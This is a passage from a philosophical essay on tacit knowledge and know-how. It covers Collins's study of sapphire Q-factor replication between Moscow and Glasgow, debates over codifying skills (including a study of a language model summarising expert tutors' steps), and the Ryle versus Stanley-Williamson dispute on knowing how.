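If a crystal's own *Q* is 4×10⁸ but a laboratory measures 5×10⁷, seven-eighths of the lost energy is escaping by some other route. Accidental errors are much more likely to shorten a crystal's ringing than to lengthen it. A higher reading is therefore usually a better one, so the physicists largely avoid what Collins calls the experimenter's regress, the circle of judging an experiment by its result and the result by the experiment.

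In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions without getting a *Q* above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said.

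The Glasgow group trusted Checkhov because they had watched him work, though they could reasonably have become suspicious by then. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸. They got a similar result with a crystal grown in America. A group member who had been present during the visits later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians there.

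The American crystals are important evidence because, without them, the Russian sapphire itself might have explained the results. Western physicists had wondered about this, and the Russians had done nothing to clear it up. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026), a plan for a new gravitational wave detector, explains that *Q* depends not only on the material but also on the quality and orientation of the crystal, its surface, the stresses left in it and how it hangs. Strictly speaking, then, sapphire has no single *Q* for a laboratory to measure.

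Glasgow's best value was also lower than Moscow's. Sneddon's Glasgow thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (2001), reports 2.59×10⁸ as the highest figure outside Russia. *Substrate mechanical loss studies* (Rowan, 2002) lists Moscow values above 4×10⁸ alongside more recent values of about 2.7×10⁸ for American sapphire. The gap had shrunk from a factor of eight to about one and a half, and differences between crystals could explain the rest.

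Sapphire did not become the usual mirror material. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016) explains that it is unsuitable at room temperature because it expands too much when heated, though KAGRA, a Japanese detector that runs at very low temperatures, uses it. The measurement became less useful to the physicists when their plans changed, but it was still just as accurate.

### Collins's five kinds, and later three

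Collins defines tacit knowledge broadly, as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulas, diagrams or words. He distinguishes five kinds:

- **Concealed knowledge** is what people keep to themselves, or what a journal has no room for. The laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing were concealing knowledge.
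- **Mismatched salience** occurs when the two sides pay attention to different things. The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told something, and the learner doesn't know to ask. This seems to be what happened with the long lead.
- **Ostensive knowledge** is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not by words or pictures.
- **Unrecognised knowledge** is what experts do without realising that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing. A builder who copied the frame around the capacitor because everyone had one would have learned about inductance in this way.
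- **Uncognizable knowledge** includes abilities such as speaking one's own language grammatically, which people learn by unconscious imitation. Collins also calls it "uncognized", because people disagree about whether science will eventually explain it.

In a working paper of the same title, Collins (2000) gives the varnish on Stradivari's violins as an example of unrecognised knowledge, saying that its importance had only just come to light. The published article omits the example. Claims about unrecognised knowledge are risky because someone has to show that the habit matters, and an old workshop may have many habits that don't.

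The sapphire case contains several kinds of unwritten know-how. Collins often puts a detail under more than one kind, and some of his classifications are debatable. The last column of the table gives a note that someone in Moscow could have sent to Glasgow.

| What the Glasgow group learned | Kind | What a note could have told them |
|---|---|---|
| To use a weaker vacuum for trial runs | Concealed or mismatched salience | Pump for half as long until the final measurement. |
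| To use a very short suspension | Concealed or mismatched salience | Make the loop as short as you can. |
| To keep adjusting the clamp | Ostensive, with elements of mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge | Grip the thread sharply where it enters the clamp, without cutting it. Try again if *Q* is low. |
| To use fine Chinese silk instead of piano wire | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | Use this silk, and save tungsten wire for the end. |
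| How far to polish the tungsten | Ostensive | Polish it carefully, though nobody could say exactly how much. |
| How to grease the thread | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | Use a very thin film of lard. |
| To be patient | Collins does not classify it; mismatched salience fits best | Keep making small changes for days, even if *Q* seems to have settled. |

The greasing was more elaborate than the note suggests. Checkhov rubbed lard into a thick Italian thread, wiped most of it off and hung the crystal in the thread, which left a faint track of grease. He then rehung the crystal in fine silk that sat in this track. Alternatively, he drew the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found by trial and error that some people's skin worked much better than others'. Their notebook recorded a switch "from George-grease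 back to Fred-grease". Fred's skin was a useful material, and what the group learned about it was an ordinary fact they could write down, not tacit knowledge.

Collins finds no uncognizable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the same broad language of science. Both groups may have relied on such knowledge, but that would not explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

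In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced this scheme with three kinds of tacit knowledge, distinguished by why people have not made it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell one another but don't, because of secrecy, lack of space, or not knowing what the other person needs. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks we could ride by following written rules if bicycles fell slowly enough for us to keep up. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living among its members. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users expect. Scholars disagree about whether a community holds such knowledge in common.

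The concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognised kinds all become relational, and uncognizable knowledge mostly becomes collective, so nearly everything in the table is relational. Finely adjusting the clamp and thread may also have required a somatic skill, but the 2001 article does not count this as tacit knowledge. It mentions poor hand-eye coordination as a separate reason some scientists cannot do an experiment.

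### Untold facts and the Australian result

A critic could object that the Glasgow group was mostly missing facts that nobody had told them. Collins put many of these facts into a journal article, and some were already in print. In a 1985 book, Braginsky and two colleagues advised putting a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. The book also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension.

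Once physicists knew the method, they could also report it in an ordinary sentence. In *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, Willems and Busby (2003) describe measurements at Caltech on 40-kilogram sapphires. They say they polished the wires and greased them with lard, and they report values of at least 2×10⁸. They may not have learned the method by reading, since Caltech, Glasgow and Moscow State were by then partners in the same research programme.

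Collins can reply that a reader may see a fact in print without knowing that it matters. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables, and a book that gave equal attention to all of them would be useless. Collins points out that readers could easily take the short thread in the diagram for a schematic drawing. The Glasgow group had been using a synthetic grease called Apiezon, so they knew that grease was needed but apparently not that the kind of grease made a difference. This explains why the know-how was hard to pass on, but it could still be stated, since "the length in this drawing is literal" is a clear sentence. Collins himself suggests that scientists write more down, reporting how many months and runs their first success took and how many runs a measurement still takes, so that others know how long to persevere.

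The right amount of grease is the best candidate for something that words could not convey. A member of the Glasgow group whom Collins calls Ericson said there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much". With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. But Ericson gave this explanation after a run had produced a slightly disappointing *Q*. It would have been a better test to have him judge the grease before each run and see whether he could predict the result. Even if he had succeeded, someone could still have weighed the lard or measured the width of the track, though the physicists had no need to because looking was easier.

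Collins mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire, which bears on whether contact was needed at all. He does not name the group, which may have been the one at the University of Western Australia in Perth. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, by Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, describes the Perth group's work and reports a *Q* of 1.4×10⁸ at room temperature. That result was probably not the one Collins meant, because it was obtained with niobium wire, and the group's best result with tungsten was only 6×10⁷.

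The 1985 book gave the Perth group a useful formula for the energy lost through the suspension. The loss is greatest when the crystal's frequency matches one of the wire's own. For a wire of length *l* in which waves travel at speed *v*, these frequencies are *v*/2*l* apart. Bourhill and colleagues put *v* at 2,200 metres per second for niobium, so the gap is 1.1 kilohertz for a wire one metre long and 11 kilohertz for one of 10 centimetres. Checkhov used a short wire because it is less likely to match the crystal by accident. The formula is not a complete recipe, though. Bourhill and colleagues say that it agrees with experiments only qualitatively, and they had to make a new suspension for each length they tried.

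The Australian physicists in Perth may have talked to the Moscow group, since both belonged to the same small field. If they did work independently, contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary. Collins accepts this, and says that scientists can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing a new method or reinventing the old one. The laser case was similar, since a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with one version of the laser. Collins's claim is then only that people need contact to learn someone else's method. But if we call every success without contact a reinvention, no evidence could count against that claim. Knowing how much time contact saves would be more informative, but we can't tell from either case. The Glasgow group still needed about a year after the first visits.

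The Australian work is better evidence that the know-how was about the world. Locke and colleagues tested the advice about grease on wires of four lengths, and greasing raised *Q* every time, by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.5. With a 36.5-millimetre wire, *Q* went from 2×10⁷ to 9×10⁷. If greasing had only been a Moscow custom, it should not have worked in Perth. The need to reduce friction was physical, even if the choice between lard and grease from the back of Fred's ear was partly a matter of convention.

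Bourhill and colleagues managed without grease or any other lubricant. They cut their sapphire into a dumbbell and hung it by the narrow neck, which hardly moves in the vibrations they wanted to measure. They reached a *Q* of about 8×10⁷ at 127 kilohertz. That is lower than Glasgow's figure, but the product of *Q* and frequency, which they use to compare crystals vibrating at different rates, equalled the best anyone had measured in sapphire at room temperature.

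## Whether unwritten know-how can be put into words

Collins wrote down most of what the Glasgow group had been missing, including the lard. Some economists think that people could write down most tacit knowledge in the same way, but that doing so would cost more than it is worth.

### The cost of writing it down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that economists had begun to use the word "tacit" for almost any knowledge that nobody had codified (turned into written instructions, rules or data that others can use). In their view, people usually leave such knowledge uncodified because the costs of codifying it outweigh the benefits, not because words cannot express it.

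Suppose a manual takes *c* days to write and saves *s* days of training per learner. With *n* learners, it saves time overall if *ns* > *c*. If an expert takes 60 days to write the manual and it saves 10 days per learner, it saves time overall only with more than six learners. A carmaker may train thousands of people, but only a handful of laboratories wanted to hang a sapphire cylinder from a greased thread. The Moscow group therefore had little reason to write a thorough manual, whether or not words could have conveyed the method.

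Cowan and colleagues also warned that people may seem to work from tacit knowledge when they are relying on a text they know so well that they don't need to open it. They called such a text a displaced codebook. For example, a visitor who sees a physicist choose a capacitor without looking anything up may think the physicist is using intuition, when the physicist learned how to choose it from a textbook as a student.

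Whether a manual is worth writing also depends on who would do the work and who would benefit. A full manual for the TEA laser would have taken its writers time and mostly helped their rivals. Workers can have similar reasons for leaving things unwritten. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people have exploited the unclear line between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to protect their professional autonomy. A foreman may say that nobody could write down his job because it is true or because he wants to protect his position.

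Cost doesn't explain every case so easily. Cardiff University's *Publications*, a page that includes summaries of Collins's work, describes the trouble Bob Harrison had in building a second TEA laser, even though the first one he built was working on the other side of the laboratory. He was drawing on his own experience, so secrecy and the cost of writing instructions weren't obstacles. He was presumably relying on features of the first laser that he hadn't noticed, and he would have had to discover them before he could describe them. Economists can count that research as part of the cost of codification. But if they count every obstacle as a cost, and treat the impossible as infinitely expensive, no example could refute their explanation.

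In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) replied that the economists had neglected the difference between knowledge about the world (know-what) and skill or competence (know-how). A glassblower's skill depends on how glass behaves, though these labels might suggest that know-how is not about the world.

Johnson and colleagues also argued that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original characteristics. This is plausible, but the lost characteristics may not matter. The Caltech report's brief mention of lard leaves out how the grease felt, but the mention was sufficient if another laboratory could use it to get the same result.

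Their last objection was that codifying know-how is not always progress. For example, a furnace crew following a written schedule can keep using settings that suited last year's ore. That is a good reason to be careful about what to write down, but it doesn't affect whether the know-how can be written down.

### The bread-making machine

The best-known story of turning a craft skill into a specification comes from Nonaka and Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). In the mid-1980s, the Japanese firm Matsushita Electric was developing a home bread-making machine. The prototypes overcooked the crust and left the inside nearly raw. The engineers compared X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by professional bakers, but learned nothing useful.

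Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, then trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel famous for its bread. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". After about a year of trial and error, they fitted ribs inside the machine to hold the dough back while the paddle turned. The bread was good and the machine sold very well.

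Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the team had captured the baker's tacit knowledge, first in Tanaka's phrase and then in the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing what people had to do in each case.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) relies on a distinction between two types of action, which it illustrates with a salute and a greeting. A salute is what Collins calls a mimeomorphic action, because anyone who repeats the movements has saluted again. A machine can take over such an action by reproducing the movements. A greeting is polimorphic, because the right movements depend on the social situation, and the same wave or embrace may seem hostile or mad in a different one.

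Collins and Ribeiro found that the breadmaker mimics only a few of the baker's actions, all of them mechanical. It makes bread because people do the rest, such as buying yeast that is still alive, leveling off a spoonful of flour, and deciding whether a slightly sunken loaf will do for breakfast. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis" because it works only when the people around it make up for what it lacks, much as an artificial leg needs a person to walk on it.

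This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the machine contains everything the master baker knows. A baker can adjust to unfamiliar flour, whereas a simple breadmaker can't. But this doesn't show that the rest of the baker's skill is impossible to describe. Most of what home users contribute is ordinary competence that they had before they bought the machine and did not get from the baker.

Differences between users also can't explain why the later machine made better bread than the prototypes. If the same people used the same flour and got good loaves only after the engineers added the ribs, the improvement must have come from the ribs. That wouldn't show how much Tanaka's phrase had helped, since the engineers might have arrived at ribs by trial and error alone. To find out, Matsushita would have needed a second team of engineers who had never heard of the twisting stretch.

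The ribs move differently from a baker's hands but work because they have a similar effect on the dough, so the baker's method evidently relies on a fact about dough. The baker may never have thought of it as a fact, or even noticed that he was twisting.

### Showing someone how

The phrase "twisting stretch" presumably meant more to Tanaka, who had watched the baker, than to someone who had only heard it. The British philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton think that know-how often depends on context in this way, but that people can still articulate it. In *Tacit knowledge and language*, a chapter of their 2013 book, they describe tacit knowledge as "context-dependent but conceptually structured" practical knowledge. Thornton (2012) adds that a person's practical know-how is therefore continuous with the judgements they make in words.

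Gascoigne and Thornton are responding to a dilemma. If tacit knowledge is knowledge, the person must know something, but then it is hard to see why they can't say what it is. Gascoigne and Thornton answer that the person can say it, as long as we let demonstrations count. A physicist who cannot describe the right amount of grease can rub some onto a thread and say "like this". The words and the action together express what the physicist knows, but only to someone able to follow.

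Jason Stanley, an intellectualist, makes a similar point in *Know How* (2011). He imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can hardly form a sentence but knows how to fight left-handed opponents. The boxer can act out his response to a punch and say that this is how he deals with it. Stanley thinks the boxer is expressing knowledge of a fact, namely that this is a way to fight a left-hander. If so, the boxer's difficulty in describing his skill is no evidence that it is something other than factual knowledge.

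It is debatable whether saying "like this" while demonstrating a technique puts anything into words. The same phrase could accompany tying a knot or kneading dough, and it would have been useless in a letter from Moscow to Glasgow. A film would have been better, but it would not have shown how hard to grip the thread. The learner also has to work out which parts of a demonstration matter. When Checkhov drew silk across the bridge of his nose, an observer had to realise that the grease mattered rather than the nose. A glassblower who usually taps the pipe twice will also do so when demonstrating, whether or not the taps have any effect.

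Oliver Belas objects that Gascoigne and Thornton confuse having concepts with knowing propositions. He thinks skilled actions exercise capacities that we may be aware of but that have no propositional structure at their core. On this view, the boxer's "this" points to his skill without stating it.

Belas is right that pointing to something isn't enough to show knowledge. Someone can point to a sieve and say that it sorts gravel like this, even though the sieve knows nothing. But the boxer can also choose what to demonstrate, reject a bad imitation and correct the learner's feet. This makes it more plausible that he knows something, though it's unclear whether what he knows is a proposition.

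Experts can also say useful things that fall well short of a full description. Trevor Pinch, Collins and Larry Carbone observed a veterinary surgeon who could not find the ferret uterus she or he was trying to remove. The surgeon repeated the search six times and then closed the wound. According to Cardiff University's summary, the surgeon could tell a novice to repeat such a search about half a dozen times before stopping. This advice keeps the novice from giving up after one attempt or going on for a hundred, though it does not explain how to search. Collins advises physicists to report their number of runs for the same purpose.

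### A language model and expert tutors

If experts cannot describe what they do, an observer may be able to work it out. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this for mathematics tutoring, then tested whether its description helped beginners.

The study used 700 short exchanges between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, collected by an earlier team. Each exchange ended with a mistake by the child and came with a novice tutor's real reply and a reply that an expert tutor wrote later. The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. Each step had a menu of options.

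Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They also had it write a three-step version, the same length as the experts' own account, and another version without seeing any exchanges.

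They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Each person saw one of these sets of steps, or no steps, and replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average gap between the experts' scores and the novices' scores on the same exchanges. A negative gap means the novices scored slightly higher.

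| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Nine steps the model wrote without seeing exchanges | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps the model inferred from exchanges | 94 | 0.46 |
| Eight steps the model inferred from exchanges | 91 | −0.09 |

The eight inferred steps reduced the gap by about half a point more than the experts' own account did, a statistically significant difference. But the advantage was mainly in caring (0.82 points), with no significant difference in usefulness. Two of the eight steps were to be encouraging, and around 60% of the replies from novices given the eight steps opened with something like "Good try".

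The experts listed "Encourage the student" as an option in their account, but readers could easily miss it among the others. So this part of the result is better evidence that the experts gave encouragement too little emphasis than that they were unable to mention it. The format probably mattered too, since the model's three-step version was no better than the experts' account, although it came from the same exchanges as the eight-step version. Still, the model seems to have learned something from the exchanges, because the nine steps it wrote without them were much less helpful than the eight it wrote with them.

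The scores are also an imperfect measure of good tutoring, and nobody tested whether children learned more. When eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from two university teaching websites led to overall scores about as high as the eight steps did, although the replies were less useful.

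Despite these limits, the experiment supports the weak thesis that an observer can sometimes state what the knower cannot. It also shows that success depends on the observer. Two models from 2025 gave broadly similar results when they inferred the steps, wrote the replies and scored them. With a weaker model from early 2024, replies written using the inferred steps were no better than replies written without guidance.

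The experiment doesn't settle the strong thesis that there is know-how nobody could state. The model's output described part of what the experts did, and there may have been more that neither it nor the experts captured. The estimate for the best group was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to 0.61, so we cannot conclude that those novices were as good as the experts. The novices also already knew how to do arithmetic and talk to children, much as the owner of a breadmaker knows how to measure flour.

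Tutoring by text is also an unusually favourable case, because the experts' behaviour consisted of written sentences and so the model had a complete record of it. To do the same for glassblowing, someone would first have to record the breath, the heat and the turning of the pipe.

### Whether some know-how is unwritable by nature

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no amount of recording would be enough to put such know-how into words. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a character in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with extraordinary skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago, and so on. Cheng says such know-how is tacit because of its structure, not because there is too much to write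 down. If-then rules deal with separate cases, whereas the cook's variables change continuously and affect one another.

This is a good reason not to expect a short list of rules for carving an ox. But people can describe continuous relationships exactly. Polanyi's formula for the bicycle does this in one line, and engineers routinely write equations for quantities that affect one another from moment to moment. Cheng counts formulas among our "discrete" tools because they consist of separate symbols, but those symbols can describe something continuous.

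Rules can also approximate a continuous skill, since a cut only has to be accurate enough. Cheng lists seven variables for the cook. Dividing each into ten levels gives a table of ten million combinations. Nobody could carve by consulting it, but that is because of its size, which is the explanation Cheng wanted to replace.

Cheng also argues from the history of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from interviews with human experts. Language models can do far more than these programs, and Cheng infers that no set of readable rules could describe everything such a model does. However, the failure of the rules people wrote in the 1980s doesn't show that a much longer set would fail. A language model is a finite list of numbers with instructions for calculating with them. Although nobody could learn a skill by reading them, the numbers and instructions are a complete written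 description of how the model works.

Collins instead argues that the limit is social. In his view, the limits of the human body and brain don't affect whether we can build a skill into a machine, but machines lack a community's collective tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne apply this to language models, which learn mainly from written text. Scientists at the frontier of a field work out much of what they think by talking in small groups of experts. When Collins showed gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their methods, they recognized it as fringe and chose not to pursue it, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of its author or journal.

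Collins and Thorne also gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant tries to find a car behind one of three doors with goats behind the others. In their version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. Every model's answer was aimed at winning the car, but all ten people whose answers were counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne left out four other people, two of whom gave no explanation.

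The tests date from April 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle once people had written about it, and they attribute much of the models' apparent progress to such changes in the written record. But if a later model solves it, we won't know whether it found the answer in its training text or became better at reasoning. We could only tell by testing it on unpublished puzzles.

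Their point about conversation is more relevant to process know-how, but it concerns access to what experts already put into words. The physicists' conversations are undocumented, but a microphone in the room could give a model access to them. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might one day learn from experts' talk in this way, although they think it would still lack the broad apprenticeship in physics that the experts had before they specialised.

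They also accept that relational tacit knowledge, which is merely untold, can become explicit, but add that new tacit knowledge keeps appearing as a science advances. The same is probably true in a factory, where a crew may learn to cope with a new furnace lining long before anyone writes down how. There could therefore always be some unwritten know-how, even if people eventually write down each piece of it.

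### Whether unwritable know-how could be knowledge

Even if some know-how can't be written down, it may still be knowledge, because people can express it by demonstration. If a glassblower can show a learner the right breath and pick out a wrong one, we can identify what she knows even if we can't write it down. The objection that there is nothing in particular she knows would be serious if nobody could express the know-how in any way.

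Thornton makes a related point in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), where he argues that Collins blurs the distinction between knowledge and what it can be knowledge of. A physicist's equations describe the motion of a bicycle, not what the cyclist knows about riding it, so writing the equations doesn't make the cyclist's knowledge explicit. Similarly, if the motion were too complicated for anyone to describe with equations, that would not show that the cyclist knew nothing.

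Outside the crafts, we already accept that people can know things they cannot put into words. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be strange for someone to know the height and be unable to say it, but not strange for them to know the sound and be unable to describe it. Someone who can reliably tell a clarinet from an oboe knows the sound, and a written description would not make that knowledge more genuine. Likewise, the glassblower's know-how could still be knowledge even if it could not be written down.

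## Knowing how and knowing that

Intellectualists think the glassblower's know-how is knowledge of a fact, even if she can't put that fact into words. Ryle rejected this view, which he called the "intellectualist legend", and most philosophers agreed with him until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the debate with a paper defending it.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's best-known argument begins with the observation that people can think well or badly, just as they can pour metal well or badly. If doing anything intelligently meant first doing some intelligent thinking, that thinking would need some earlier thinking, and nobody could ever start. One version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

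1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate the proposition.

The second premise is intellectualism, which Ryle assumes in order to refute it. When a founder pours bronze, the first premise implies that she uses her knowledge of how to pour. The second implies that this is knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that tilting the crucible slowly is a way to pour. The third implies that she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something people do, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate, which is knowledge of another proposition that she must also contemplate. This sequence would never end, so she could never pour the bronze. Since people do pour bronze, at least one premise is false.

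Ryle rejected intellectualism, but the other premises are easier to give up. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leave a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. They use their knowledge that this opens the door without having to formulate the thought. If Ginet is right, the third premise is false. Some scholars think Ryle only wanted to show that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it, in which case Ginet agrees with him.

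Stanley and Williamson also followed Ginet in restricting the first premise. A clown who tumbles on purpose is using knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips is not. The premise therefore holds only for intentional actions, and contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light does not set out to contemplate the fact that it is red. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, suggested that such contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. That is possible, but the regress requires this to happen every time anyone uses what they know, and there seems to be little reason to believe that it does.

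Later versions of the argument do not rely on contemplation. In one version, the premise is that using knowledge of a fact always requires knowing how to use it. This is somewhat plausible, because an apprentice may know that bronze is ready at a certain colour and fail to apply this when the colour appears. On the intellectualist view, the missing know-how would be knowledge of a further fact, which the apprentice would also have to know how to use, and so on. Intellectualists reply that using what we know is often more like a reflex than an action. Stanley adds that if using facts requires know-how, using know-how should require more know-how, so Ryle would face a regress too.

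Brian Weatherson's 2017 version of the regress argument concerns intelligent performances, whether or not they are intentional. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot acts intelligently, even without deciding to remember. People can also apply a fact intelligently or stupidly, for instance by choosing a maxim that does or doesn't suit the situation. If applying a fact intelligently always takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, then applying one fact intelligently requires applying another intelligently, and so on. The regress depends on know-how guiding every step, but intellectualists can answer that an intelligent performance may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

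Intellectualists who give this answer must say that people sometimes apply a fact appropriately without further knowledge guiding them. They can accept this, but it means that knowing facts produces skilled action only in someone who already has certain capacities, which is much the same as the modest conclusion of Polanyi's regress.

In 1946 Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another truth, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. A foundry apprentice could be stuck in the same way if he knew the rule "pour when the surface clears", saw that the surface had cleared, and did nothing. Stanley could reply that such a person hasn't really understood the word "if"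 or "when". But that reply depends on the controversial theory that understanding such a word includes being disposed to draw the right inferences.

### What an intellectualist thinks the founder knows

Stanley and Williamson's positive argument is about language. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. Similarly, a founder who knows when to pour knows a fact about the right time. They thought it would be strange if "knows how to pour" worked differently, and proposed the following analysis:

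*S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way w of doing A, S knows that w is a way for S to do A, and S thinks of w in a practical manner.*

Knowing one way is enough, since a cook with only one pasta recipe still knows how to make pasta. It must be a way for S in particular, not just for somebody. The analysis also concerns what S can do, not what S ought to do.

The argument works less well in some other languages. Russian has a verb for knowing how to do something, *umetj*, which never takes a question or a "that" clause. A Russian speaker can, without contradiction, use the ordinary verb for knowing to say that John knows how to play the piano and *umetj* to say that he doesn't. Intellectualists can reply that the first statement is about how people in general play and the second is about how John himself can play. Even so, drawing conclusions about the founder's knowledge from English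 grammar seems risky.

Suppose a founder judges whether a melt is ready to pour by drawing a steel rod across the surface and watching how quickly the skin closes behind it. On the analysis, she knows how to judge the melt if she knows that this is a way for her to tell whether it is ready, and thinks of that way in a practical manner. She doesn't need to be able to give the speed in millimetres per second, explain why it matters, or use a thermometer.

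The founder's know-how is different from the judgement it produces. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, give the example of a wine-taster who knows, through skill at tasting, that a wine is a Bordeaux. The founder likewise comes to know that this melt is ready. Ryle could accept that this is ordinary knowledge of a fact about the metal. The dispute is only about the know-how she used to get it.

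She may also be wrong about her own method, perhaps thinking she goes by colour when her judgements follow the closing of the skin. People make a similar mistake when catching a ball, flicking their gaze ahead of it but believing they are watching it the whole time. It seems odd to say they know that flicking their gaze ahead is a way to catch a ball, since they would deny doing it.

Intellectualists can answer by requiring less of belief. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that believing something is roughly being disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. A founder who reliably waits for the skin to close at the right speed may therefore believe that this is the sign, whatever she tells people. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, likewise rejects the assumption that knowing a fact is a contemplative state, remote from action. This makes intellectualism easier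 to defend but also brings it closer to Ryle's view, because if a belief can consist in acting appropriately, having one differs less from having the know-how Ryle described.

### The swimmer who still sinks

Ryle argued that no one could make a stupid player clever just by telling him truths. A swimming lesson shows why this is a problem for intellectualism. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way you could swim too." She is right and he believes her, so he now knows of a way to swim, but he still sinks. Similarly, the founder could draw her rod across the bronze and tell an apprentice that this is how he can judge a melt, but he might still be unable to tell a ready melt from a cold one.

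Stanley suggested that the pupil has learned only how he could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim requires knowing how he can swim in his present physical state. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that intellectualists still have a problem. In his example, a skilled swimmer called Mary forgets how she swims, but her body is otherwise unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state. It seems she would still drown. The example is a little awkward, because Mary can still swim in some sense yet can't save herself, but it suggests that the pupil lacked more than a fact about his present condition.

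This is why the analysis requires S to think of the method under what philosophers call a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and it can affect what a person does. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's sleeve is on fire may stay calm until he realises that the sleeve is his own. He was already looking at the right sleeve, but not thinking of it in a way that would make him put out the fire. Likewise, the pupil and the instructor may have the same way of swimming in mind, but the pupil thinks of it as something he has watched, and the instructor as something to do.

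Critics found the idea of practical modes of presentation obscure, and the philosopher Carlotta Pavese tried to clarify it by comparing them to computer programs. A program divides a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. The founder's "program" for judging a melt might include moving the rod at a steady speed, watching the gap behind it, and comparing how the skin closes with how it closed in earlier melts. She can judge the melt because she can do each of these. The apprentice has the instruction "judge the melt by the skin" but can't yet carry out some of the steps.

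The comparison also helps answer another of Ryle's objections, that we can tell someone a truth suddenly, whereas people learn procedures gradually and can partly know how to do something. Pavese replies that people can also partly know who came to a party, by knowing some of the names. An apprentice could gradually learn a fact about judging melts by mastering more and more of the practical answer.

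On Pavese's account, though, nobody can think of a task practically without being able to do it. John Koethe had already worried that practical modes of presentation presuppose the know-how they are supposed to explain. If the apprentice and the founder both know that watching the skin is a way to judge a melt, and differ only in whether they can do it, then the ability alone seems to explain why only the founder knows how.

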